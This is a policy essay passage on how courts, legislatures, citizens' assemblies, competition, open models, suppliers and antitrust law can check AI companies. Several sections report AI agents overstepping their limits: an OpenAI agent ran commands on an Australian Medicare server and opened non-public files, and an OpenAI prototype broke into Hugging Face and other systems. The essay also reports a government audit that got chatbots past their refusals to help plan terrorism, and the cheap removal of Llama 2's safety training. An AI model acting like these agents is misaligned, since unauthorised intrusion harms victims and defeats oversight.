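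States can sometimes correct this imbalance. In 2007 Massachusetts persuaded the Supreme Court that the Environmental Protection Agency needed a lawful reason for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. A state could try a similar suit over AI, but only if Congress had first given an agency a relevant power or duty.

Informal pressure is harder to challenge because there may be no official decision for a court to overturn, as when the White House task force tells companies that reporting an incident is "not optional". The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that officials may not threaten private companies in order to punish someone else's speech, but a company has to prove that the threat was made.

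### Why courts gather little power

Judges can badly damage one company, but they have few opportunities to build up power over the whole field. They must wait for somebody to bring a case. They hear both sides, usually in public, and publish reasons for important decisions, which a higher court can overturn. They also need other officials to enforce their orders. In 2026 nine state courts were considering similar consumer claims against OpenAI, so capturing a single judge would not have decided all of them.

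The same features make courts slow. Musk sued in 2024, and the main question was still open two years later. Nine courts may also reach nine different answers. Reconciling them would take years of appeals, during which a frontier laboratory can release several models.

Judges also depend on experts to explain the evidence, and each side normally pays its own. A judge can appoint a neutral expert instead, but most qualified people have ties to an AI laboratory.

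Many disputes never reach a public courtroom. OpenAI's American terms of use send most disputes with users to private arbitration, where there is no jury and very little chance of appeal. The terms don't bind people who never agreed to them, such as the families in Tumbler Ridge, but a company can offer any victim a larger settlement in return for silence. The victim may be better off, but other people with the same problem learn nothing. Judges could refuse to seal information about continuing dangers to the public, as some states already require.

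Governments can also keep evidence out of court by claiming that it contains military secrets. In 1953 the US Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from three widows on those grounds, although no judge had read it. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance, and the families found no secrets worth protecting. A court still refused to reopen the case. A military that used an AI system recklessly could make the same claim about the records of an accident.

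### A court that hears only one side

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court shows how much a court's value depends on open argument. Its judges decide in secret whether the government may spy on suspected foreign agents, and they usually hear only from the government. From 1979 to 2012 the court approved nearly 34,000 applications and rejected about a dozen.

Those figures make the court look more passive than it was, because officials often revise or withdraw a request when a judge seems doubtful. The court's presiding judge reported that about 24 per cent of requests over three months in 2013 changed substantially during review. Later statistics include such changes, and in 2017 the court received 1,614 applications, changed 391, refused 50 in part and refused 26 completely. Ordinary judges also approve almost every police wiretap after hearing only one side, but a defendant can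 usually challenge the wiretap at trial.

Even careful judges can make the wrong decision if nobody tells them what an application leaves out. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in them, including omitted facts that weakened the case for surveillance. Page's lawyers could have pointed out some of these, but he didn't know about the applications.

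The court was also more willing than an ordinary court to accept the government's reading of the law. From 2006 it repeatedly allowed the National Security Agency to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of this in 2013, when a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked one of the court's orders. Opponents could then prove that the programme affected them, and in 2015 a federal appeals court that heard both sides ruled that the law had never authorised it.

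Congress responded that year by letting the surveillance court call on outside lawyers with security clearance when a case raises a new legal question. The judges can decline to appoint one, and the lawyers advise the court rather than represent the person under surveillance. If a court ever reviews secret orders to stop or seize an AI model, a cleared lawyer should oppose the government in every case and have the right to appeal. This would cost little, since there would be far fewer such orders than wiretaps.

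## Legislatures, elections and citizens' assemblies

A legislature can investigate an AI company without waiting for an injured party to sue, and it can change the law in response to what it finds. Its main tools are summoning witnesses, compelling people to hand over documents, granting or refusing public money, and passing laws.

The Australian Senate can summon people to answer questions or produce documents, and anyone who refuses may be in contempt. The penalty can be up to six months in prison, or a fine of up to A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for a company, according to the Parliament of Australia's guide to witnesses. The Senate seldom uses these powers because most witnesses come when invited.

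A legislature's power to refuse funding works best against the government's own projects. In 2003 the US Congress cut off funds for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme to search databases of personal records for signs of terrorism. Parts of the work continued under other names at the National Security Agency, so cutting funds may not stop a secret programme. Refusing funding has less effect on a large AI company, which can afford to lose a government contract.

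Changing the law is the strongest tool because a statute can bind every company at once, but it is usually the slowest. Australia used most of these tools in 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website.

### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then turned to a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the site's server without a password, and opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

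Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to show who knew about the breach and when. OpenAI's security staff had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI took at least another 29 days to tell the Australian government, by emailing an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, noticed the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

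On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, testified in Sydney before a committee of 12 members of parliament from the government, the opposition and outside both. He apologised and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. Kwon said staff had wanted more facts before they contacted anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that they didn't call a minister because they had treated the breach as a technical matter for technical staff. He promised that OpenAI would in future notify victims even if it didn't yet understand what had happened. The week before, it had told the state of New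 South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

The hearing therefore produced an explanation and a public promise that Australians can hold OpenAI to. Police also told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of Australian news coverage.

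### What the hearing could not compel

Sam Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon instead (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). A separate Senate inquiry had also called Altman and Dario Amodei (AsiaOne, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026), but both companies decided not to attend (The Straits Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1*, 2026). The Senate can summon foreigners only while they are in Australia. It can also summon a foreign company's local subsidiary, but the people who know what happened may all work in San Francisco. The maximum fine for a company would do little to persuade them to travel, since OpenAI says it spends that much about every 50 minutes reviewing its old test records.

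The committee also had no way to check what the companies told it, because the records belong to them. Kwon said OpenAI had found no further breaches of Australian websites, and Anthropic's head of safeguards said a search of hundreds of millions of records had found none by its models. Both statements may be true. An earlier Senate committee also had trouble getting information in 2024, and TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* quotes its complaint about large technology companies' "disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions". That committee recommended an AI law, but Australia still had none when the agent opened the Medicare files.

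Australian law also prevents a court from using a witness's testimony to parliament against that witness. This makes it safer for witnesses to be candid, but a prosecutor would need other evidence to prove what Kwon admitted. The protection applies only in Australia, so it might not stop an American plaintiff from quoting him.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies, and said it would consider making it a crime to fail to prevent certain harms by AI. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) notes that the full review remains unpublished. According to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, the planned law would require companies to report incidents quickly and let outsiders evaluate their models, and a new regulator could impose what ministers call "significant penalties". The government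 expects to introduce the law in 2027. The government had set up a task force before Kwon testified, so the breach probably did more than the hearing to prompt these plans.

The inquiry's chair, Jo Briskey, belongs to the governing Labor party, and members of a governing party have less reason to embarrass their own ministers. The emails that revealed the nine-day delay became public because Fatima Payman, a senator who left Labor in 2024, requested them. They also show that government staff were worried OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. A parliament is a much better check on a government when someone outside the majority can demand documents.

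### Congress and the Hugging Face breach

The US Congress can summon Altman, because he lives in the United States, but by early December 2026 it had relied on letters. In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins and called for hearings (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). House members also asked OpenAI to provide its internal logs of the Hugging Face breach by 24 August. OpenAI supplied some of them a week late (Mother Jones, *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI*, 2026). The Democrats were in the minority, so they couldn't issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents.

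Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into OpenAI on 9 September and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He asked why it had continued its tests after seeing the agents misbehave, and requested a list of every time its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. He also had doubts about the investigation by METR and Redwood. Its researchers could not question the model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI had redacted important details about it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

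OpenAI told the press that it had already investigated the incident and published a detailed report. Hawley's inquiry had produced no known findings by early December. Mother Jones called the inquiry a "mild concession" to public anger, which may be too harsh, since a letter is the normal first step toward a subpoena. But subpoenas have limits too, because Congress usually relies on the Justice Department to prosecute people who defy them, and the department answers to a president who has just signed an accord with OpenAI.

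Following the November 2026 elections, Democrats will take control of both chambers in January. Hawley will lose his chair, and the House members whose letters OpenAI answered late will be in the majority party, which can issue subpoenas. Democrats may still struggle to pass a law. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards, and that Congress did little about it. Senator Bernie Sanders has announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules, and to ban "superintelligent" AI altogether.

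Legislators can abuse their powers of inquiry. In the 1950s, congressional committees ruined people's careers by questioning them in public about communist friends. In 1957 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of John Watkins, a union organiser who had refused to name former communists, and held that Congress may not expose people for the sake of exposure. The US Constitution also forbids Congress to pass laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. And since a legislature needs a majority to act, one hostile member can do only limited damage to a company. These protections weaken when a single leader controls the majority.

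### Who helps legislators understand the answers

A legislator who doesn't understand an answer can't press for a better one. Congress once had an agency to help with this, the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress authorised it in 1972, and it began work in 1974. It had about 140 permanent staff and drew on many outside experts. Its board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from both chambers, so neither party could easily steer its studies.

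Congress closed the office in 1995, saving about $22 million a year. Some Republicans thought it had been hostile to missile defence. Its reports also often took more than a year, which would be too slow for advanced AI. A new office would need to produce short assessments within weeks, though its staff could spend longer on the hardest questions.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken over some of this work. At the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, it secretly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan terrorist attacks. All four refused at first, but within 12 hours each had given information on matters such as targets and equipment, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). OpenAI objected that the auditors had used an old version of ChatGPT.

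The test gave Hassan, who plans hearings in the new Congress, evidence no company had selected for her. But the auditors used the chatbots much as customers do, so they learned nothing about unreleased models such as the one that attacked Hugging Face. They would need access to the laboratories, or help from an evaluator who has it, to study those models.

### Oversight of secret programmes

Legislators can't question generals in an open hearing about an AI system whose existence is secret. Congress deals with secret programmes mainly through a small intelligence committee in each chamber, whose members may read classified material.

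These committees exist because informal oversight failed. For decades after the Second World War, a few senior legislators dealt privately with the intelligence agencies, and some preferred not to know the details. After newspapers reported that the CIA had spied on Americans, the Senate set up an inquiry in January 1975 under Senator Frank Church. His committee of 11 senators and its staff interviewed about 800 people and found that the CIA had opened Americans' letters and plotted to kill foreign leaders. They also found that the FBI had tried to break up lawful political groups and sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself.

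The Church Committee also found that three telegraph companies had given the National Security Agency and its predecessors copies of international telegrams for 30 years without a warrant, relying on private assurances from officials. An AI company could give a spy agency its users' conversations in the same way. Congress responded to the committee's findings by making its intelligence committees permanent and, in 1978, creating the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

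Permanent legislative committees haven't solved the problem of overseeing secret programmes. In 2003 the White House told a handful of legislators that it was wiretapping without warrants. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to Vice-President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't judge the programme without consulting his staff, which he wasn't allowed to do because the programme was secret. The public learned of the wiretapping from a newspaper two years later. Agencies may also spy on the committees that oversee them. In 2014 the CIA's director apologised after his staff had searched computers that Senate investigators were using.

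A legislator in Rockefeller's position would understand even less if the secret were a military AI system. Congress could let each member of the intelligence committees bring an engineer with security clearance to every briefing. It could also limit how long members serve on the committees, so that they don't grow too close to the agencies. The Senate had an eight-year limit for this reason, but dropped it in 2004 because members were leaving just as they became knowledgeable. Keeping experienced staff while rotating the senators would preserve much of that knowledge.

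### Elections, company money and ballot measures

Voters can remove a legislator who ignores the dangers of AI, but each voter has one vote to cover everything from taxes to war. A politician can safely ignore a popular view on AI if few people base their vote on it.

Regulation is popular in polls. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. In Australia, a JWS Research poll in August 2026 found that 44 per cent saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times. That poll was taken before the public knew about the Medicare breach. Such polls show which way opinion leans, but they give little indication of which rules people would choose after hearing the objections.

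AI companies and their investors, by contrast, care a great deal about these rules and can spend heavily to influence them. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports safety rules. It is better to have money on both sides, but AI companies still decide which candidates get help. A fund can have an effect even if it loses, because other legislators will notice what happened to Bores before they sponsor a bill.

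In about half of American states, citizens can bypass the legislature by collecting enough signatures to put a law to a public vote. California requires about 547,000 signatures for an ordinary statute. The threat of a vote may be enough to make legislators act. In 2018 the property developer Alastair Mactaggart had enough signatures for a privacy measure that technology companies disliked, and he withdrew it once legislators passed a privacy law.

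Companies can also sponsor ballot measures. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other firms spent about $200 million on a California measure that let them treat their drivers as contractors. It won with about 59 per cent of the vote, and it required a seven-eighths majority in the legislature for most amendments. OpenAI drafted its own California measure on children and chatbots to compete with one from Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, and the two agreed on a joint proposal in January 2026. Parents may have benefited from the compromise, but a ballot measure that companies help to write can also protect those companies from stricter laws later. States could reduce this danger by letting legislators strengthen such a law by an ordinary majority.

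### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who study a public question and recommend an answer. It usually works in four steps:

1. **Random selection.** Organisers might write to 20,000 random households. If 4 per cent of them volunteer, that makes 800 people. A second lottery picks 100 of these so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education.
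2. **Briefing.** Experts and campaigners with different views explain the subject and take questions. Members usually receive pay for their time.
3. **Deliberation.** Over several weekends, members discuss the choices in small groups, with trained moderators who keep a few people from dominating.
4. **Recommendation.** Members vote on proposals and publish them with reasons. A government, parliament or company then decides what to do.

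Citizens' assemblies are hard to capture because members are chosen by lottery, so nobody knows in advance who will serve. Members don't need campaign donations or re-election, and they serve for only a few months, so a company has little time to win them over and can't count on keeping any influence it gains.

A larger assembly is also harder for a company to win over. Suppose a company has a 40 per cent chance of persuading each member, independently of the rest. It would get a majority on a 12-member committee about 16 per cent of the time, but on a 100-member assembly less than 2 per cent of the time. In practice the members are not independent, because they all hear the same briefing, so a company that could choose the speakers could win a majority without bribing anyone.

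### Trials with AI

Companies and governments have consulted the public about AI in several ways. Only some of these methods chose participants by lottery or gave them time to deliberate.

| Trial | Who took part | What they did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 American adults | Proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot | Anthropic trained an experimental model on the rules |
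| Democratic Inputs to AI, by OpenAI, 2023–24 | Ten teams with $100,000 each | Designed and tested ways to collect public views | OpenAI set up a team to continue the work |
| Taiwan's online assembly, 2024 | About 450 people, recruited by random text messages | Discussed fraudulent online adverts, many made with AI | The legislature passed a law on such adverts |
| Belgium's citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lottery | Advised on Europe's AI policy | The government received the recommendations |
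| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | More than 1,000 people from several countries | Ranked a model's possible answers | OpenAI changed parts of its Model Spec |
| Stanford University's industry forum, 2025 | Several hundred people in the United States and India | Deliberated on how AI agents should behave | The companies taking part received the results |
| Anthropic's interviews, published in 2026 | About 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Told an AI interviewer what they wanted from AI | Anthropic published its findings |

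Anthropic's 2023 trial is the clearest test of whether rules written by the public can work in a model. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The resulting rules overlapped by roughly half with those Anthropic's staff had written, and put more weight on objectivity and on people with disabilities. The model trained on them was about as good at language and mathematics as one trained on the staff's rules, and it showed less social bias in a standard test. But few of the public's rules reached Anthropic's products, although the company later added a principle on disability rights to the rules for Claude 3.

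None of these trials legally bound anyone. OpenAI compared the public's preferences with its Model Spec in 2025, but its own staff decided which differences to act on. Anthropic's 81,000 interviews reached far more people than any assembly could, but the participants were existing customers who volunteered, and they never had to settle disagreements with each other. The Taiwanese assembly probably had the most influence. Its members strongly favoured making platforms responsible for fraudulent adverts, and within months the legislature passed a law that did so. However, the decision was the legislature's, and it was already under pressure to act on fraud.

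Ireland has gone further on another subject, following a citizens' assembly with a binding referendum. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and 64 per cent of those voting in its advisory ballot favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. The government put the ban to a referendum the next year, and 66 per cent of voters chose to repeal it. A government could do the same with a question about AI, such as whether companies should need a licence to build systems more capable than people.

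### Objections and Landemore's replies

Hélène Landemore, the Yale political theorist who joined John Tasioulas in criticising OpenAI's old board, is among the best-known defenders of citizens' assemblies. She sat on the committee that ran a French assembly on assisted dying. In *Open Democracy* (2020) and *Politics Without Politicians* (2026), she argues for giving these assemblies much more power.

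Critics doubt that randomly chosen people are competent to decide about AI. Landemore replies that elected politicians aren't experts either, and that a diverse group can make better decisions than a group of clever people who think alike, because its members make different mistakes. She relies partly on a theorem by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, which gives conditions under which a random group of problem-solvers beats a group of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has argued that the theorem proves much less than its admirers think. In any case, diversity doesn't help when nobody in the group knows a necessary fact. A hundred citizens couldn't work out from a weekend's briefing whether a model was deceiving its developers, but they could reasonably decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk, once evaluators had estimated both.

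Whoever chooses an assembly's question and speakers may also decide its result. If a company asks an assembly how its chatbot should discuss politics, the members don't get to say whether the company should build a more powerful model. Landemore wants ordinary citizens to be able to put questions on the agenda, and assemblies to have a say in which experts they hear. This would help, but organisers would still write the first briefing and the summaries. AI tools raise a similar problem. In a 2024 experiment by Google DeepMind, participants preferred group statements drafted by an AI mediator to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. If an assembly on AI used that tool to summarise its members' views, it would be relying on a company with a stake in the result.

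The most common complaint about citizens' assemblies is that leaders hold them for show. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French climate assembly "without filter". Its 150 members made 149 proposals. He rejected three immediately, and his government weakened or dropped many others. The members later rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. Landemore cites this as a reason to give assemblies real power, such as the right to send a proposal to a referendum. A weaker remedy would be a law requiring the government or company to respond to each recommendation by a fixed date, either accepting it or publishing its reasons for refusing.

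The more power assemblies have, the more it matters who can correct them. Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati object in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024) that voters can't remove people who were never elected, and that citizens outside the assembly would have to trust strangers. Landemore answers that elections are a poor way of punishing bad decisions, and that openness, published reasons and regular rotation can keep an assembly honest. These protections are reasonable for a body that makes proposals, but they seem too weak for one that could stop an AI company by itself, since a member who made a terrible mistake would already have left the assembly. Referendums provide a stronger check. In 2024 Irish voters rejected two constitutional amendments that had grown out of a later assembly, though the government had changed the assembly's wording.

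Finally, an assembly may not represent everyone the decision affects. In the example of 20,000 letters, 96 per cent of households don't volunteer, and those that do are probably more interested in politics than the rest. Matching the group by age and education doesn't correct for that. Landemore wants organisers to make a special effort to bring in shy people who would never stand for election, and pay and childcare make it easier for them to accept. People abroad are harder to include. An American assembly could approve a model that puts people in Manila out of work, and they would have no seat in it. In 2021 organisers drew 100 people from around the world by lottery for a global assembly on climate change, which presented its conclusions at that year's United Nations summit. An assembly on AI could recruit in the same way, but no world government exists to carry out its recommendations,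 so it would have to persuade the few countries where the largest laboratories are based.

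## Competition, open models and suppliers as checks

Boards, regulators and citizens' assemblies try to restrain the few organisations that control advanced AI. Some researchers would rather have more organisations control it. If many companies, universities and governments had comparable models, a reckless controller's rivals would be eager to publicise its failures, and its customers could switch to them. No single body would decide who may build a model, so capturing one regulator or one laboratory would bring much less power.

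Competition and public criticism already provide some check on AI companies. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives an example in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic adopted a policy under which it could secretly worsen its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Researchers objected, and the company reversed the policy. But customers can punish a company only for what they notice, and the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no customers because OpenAI never sold it.

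### The case for spreading AI more widely

Konwinski objects mainly to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, so the best scientists can usually work on one only by joining one of a few secretive companies. He proposes a research commons, paid for by governments, philanthropists and willing companies, that would give researchers from many institutions large computers and access to the best models. He accepts that openness should have limits and that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but he argues that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

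Konwinski's main precedent is the internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open to everyone. The comparison only partly works, because each new frontier model costs a fortune to build, while using a protocol costs almost nothing. He concedes that the commons could not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but hopes limited resources would lead its researchers to ideas the laboratories have overlooked. Even without building a rival model, these researchers could repeat the tests that companies and their chosen evaluators now run, though the companies could refuse them access to the models. Whoever decided which researchers got the computers would also be a gatekeeper, but one that couldn't stop anybody from building elsewhere.

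Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on safety at OpenAI, makes a more political argument in *All Watched Over* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory. He opposes reserving advanced AI for the government and a few laboratories. He writes that Americans' loss of freedom in the McCarthy era and in Edward Snowden's time wasn't worth it, even though the Soviet spies and terrorist enemies were real. He wants people to judge both risks and safeguards on evidence rather than seek perfect safety. He also doubts that centralised control would lead to a decentralised future, since violent revolutions often end in authoritarian rule.

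Barak's historical examples may not settle the question for AI, because a pandemic started with a model's help could kill far more people than any spy did. He also admits that the economics weaken his case, because the best AI systems keep getting bigger and more expensive, whereas computers shrank from mainframes to desktop machines.

### How a small lead could become a large one

The leading AI companies restrain each other partly because none is far ahead. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. Cotra worries that once AI does much of the research on AI, a lead of a few months could mean a huge gap in ability.

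Suppose the leading company is three months ahead when its models make its research ten times as fast. By the time the second company reaches that point, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. The second company then speeds up too, but it is still three months behind, and a three-month lead now means a much larger gap in capability. A milder version of this may have begun. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, a three-month lead is equivalent to six months at the old pace.

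In Cotra's scenario, the police and armed forces might have to rely on the leading company's AI because nothing else could defend against it, or the company could keep the model to itself and use it to develop weapons. Competition would then fail as a check when people most needed it. She presents this outcome as plausible, depending on how sharply AI accelerates research. A shortage of chips could hold the leader back, and rivals could hire its staff or copy its methods.

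Cotra considers keeping several companies equally capable, but thinks it would be hard to arrange. She would instead make companies sell any model they use internally, so that rivals and governments had the same tools. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to either sell the prototype that attacked Hugging Face or not use it. An exception for models under test would avoid that problem, but a company could then keep its best model "under test" for a year. Cotra also proposes training models to obey the law instead of the company. Both rules are meant to spread power, but an outsider would still have to check that companies comply.

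### What racing does to safety

Cotra points out that a closer race also leaves each company less time for safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this problem mathematically. Each team can gain speed by skipping precautions, the first to finish wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more to winning than skill does. Danger also rises when teams know more about each other's progress, because teams that know they are level have a reason to skip precautions, while a team that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win.

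This is a reason to be careful about what companies must disclose. A report on how a model escaped its test helps everyone protect themselves, but regular updates on who is ahead could make the race worse. In this model of the race, though, companies care only about winning and avoiding disaster, while real companies also fear lawsuits and embarrassment. OpenAI paused some training and slowed its wider development after the Hugging Face break-in, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight. So a company in a race will sometimes slow down on its own, at least after the public has seen something go wrong.

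### Open models and the problem of recall

An open model has weights that anyone can download. Its users don't need the developer's continued permission, so nobody can easily cut them off. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* that users of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models lost access in June 2026 because of the White House's temporary export ban. People running a downloaded model would have kept access throughout.

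The best open models are somewhat behind the best closed ones. In September 2026, Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, with a score of 58, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 on the same index for its open MiMo-V2.6-Pro, about a fifth lower, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. The scores don't convert neatly into months or measure how much a model would help a terrorist. In October 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed by about three months on average. If the lag is still similar, a dangerous skill that first appears in a closed model could be available for download within a year.

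Once a model's weights are published, most other checks stop working, because no regulator can delete copies from thousands of private computers. Users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues undid most of the safety training in Meta's largest Llama 2 model for less than $200.

Open release also gives defenders the model, which helps them more against some dangers than others. A hospital's engineers could use it to find and repair flaws in their software before criminals exploited them, but having the model would not let anyone produce and distribute a vaccine overnight. It therefore makes sense to allow open release by default and to stop it when tests show that a model would give substantial help with weapons of mass casualty. Someone would need the authority to stop a release, and a national rule would not reach every developer. The next two open models in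 Xiaomi's comparison, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, are also Chinese.

### What suppliers can withhold

A laboratory can't train a model without chips and somewhere to run them. Chip makers can delay or refuse deliveries, within the terms of their contracts. Cloud providers can suspend a customer that breaks their rules or stops paying, and they can do so faster than a regulator could act. In January 2021, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before it stopped hosting it over violent posts, and the site stayed offline for about a month.

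A supplier would find it much harder to do this to a leading AI laboratory. Anthropic gets chips and computing capacity from several companies, so losing one would slow it down but not stop it. Its suppliers also earn more when it builds more, and many of them own part of it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) lists Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the chip manufacturer TSMC as buyers in a $26 billion private share sale alongside the company's stock-market listing. After the sale, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4 per cent.

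These suppliers' shares carry no vote on general matters. The suppliers have more leverage through their contracts, which set when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner found no evidence that anyone had used these contractual rights to pressure the company. The rights were also written to protect the suppliers' sales. AMD, for example, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as the company received and deployed AMD's chips, so Anthropic would get the money sooner if it built faster. A safety condition could work the same way, with each payment depending on an outside review, but AMD would then be asking its customer to buy chips more slowly.

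There are fewer companies further up the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train advanced AI, TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A manager at one of these firms who could decide which laboratories got chips would have more power over AI than most regulators, without having to explain those decisions to the public. A government that could pressure that manager would have the same power. A dominant supplier is therefore well placed to enforce public rules, but letting it choose them would be dangerous. For instance, it could refuse chips to any laboratory without a valid audit, as long as a public body had set that condition and the laboratory could appeal.

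### Insurers and investors

An insurer has less reason than a chip maker to want AI developed quickly, because it pays for accidents and doesn't share in the industry's growth. It can refuse cover, or charge more until a company takes precautions. American insurers helped make electricity safer in this way. In 1894 they backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, and many manufacturers came to need its approval.

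Insurers of frontier AI have few past claims to learn from, however, so they may find it easier to avoid the risk than to study it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard policy forms to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion puts pressure on a small firm whose customers insist on insurance, but a laboratory with more than $100 billion in cash can operate uninsured.

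Investors have the most influence when a company needs their money. According to Zinner, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the private sale, well above the commitments due within a year. Investors will have little leverage until it needs another large sum. Those who lose faith can sell their shares, but they sell to other investors, which takes no cash out of the company. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money later and to pay staff in stock. That gives executives a reason to avoid disasters, but also to avoid disappointing the market by delaying a model. The founders hold a majority of the votes, so they can outvote shareholders who want caution.

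Google and AMD's share purchases in the listing also turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing into cash that Anthropic can spend at once. Neither company can now attach a safety demand to that money.

### How antitrust law helps and hinders

Antitrust law helps keep control of AI dispersed by protecting competition. American law forbids mergers that would substantially reduce competition and exclusive deals that unreasonably shut out rivals. The FTC sued to block Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm, partly because Nvidia could have denied Arm's designs to competitors, and Nvidia abandoned the deal in 2022.

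The same law may also prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If five laboratories promised each other not to train a larger model before July, a court might treat them as a cartel restricting output, as Holland & Knight warn. Each laboratory is still free to slow down on its own. Executives who make an illegal agreement can go to prison for up to ten years, and victims can claim three times their losses.

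Safety is a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped American engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A contributor to *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, thinks this ruling may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition.

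Dario Amodei published his call to slow AI development on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it the same day. By 21 September, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company of coordinating to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and executives can publicly express the same opinion without making one.

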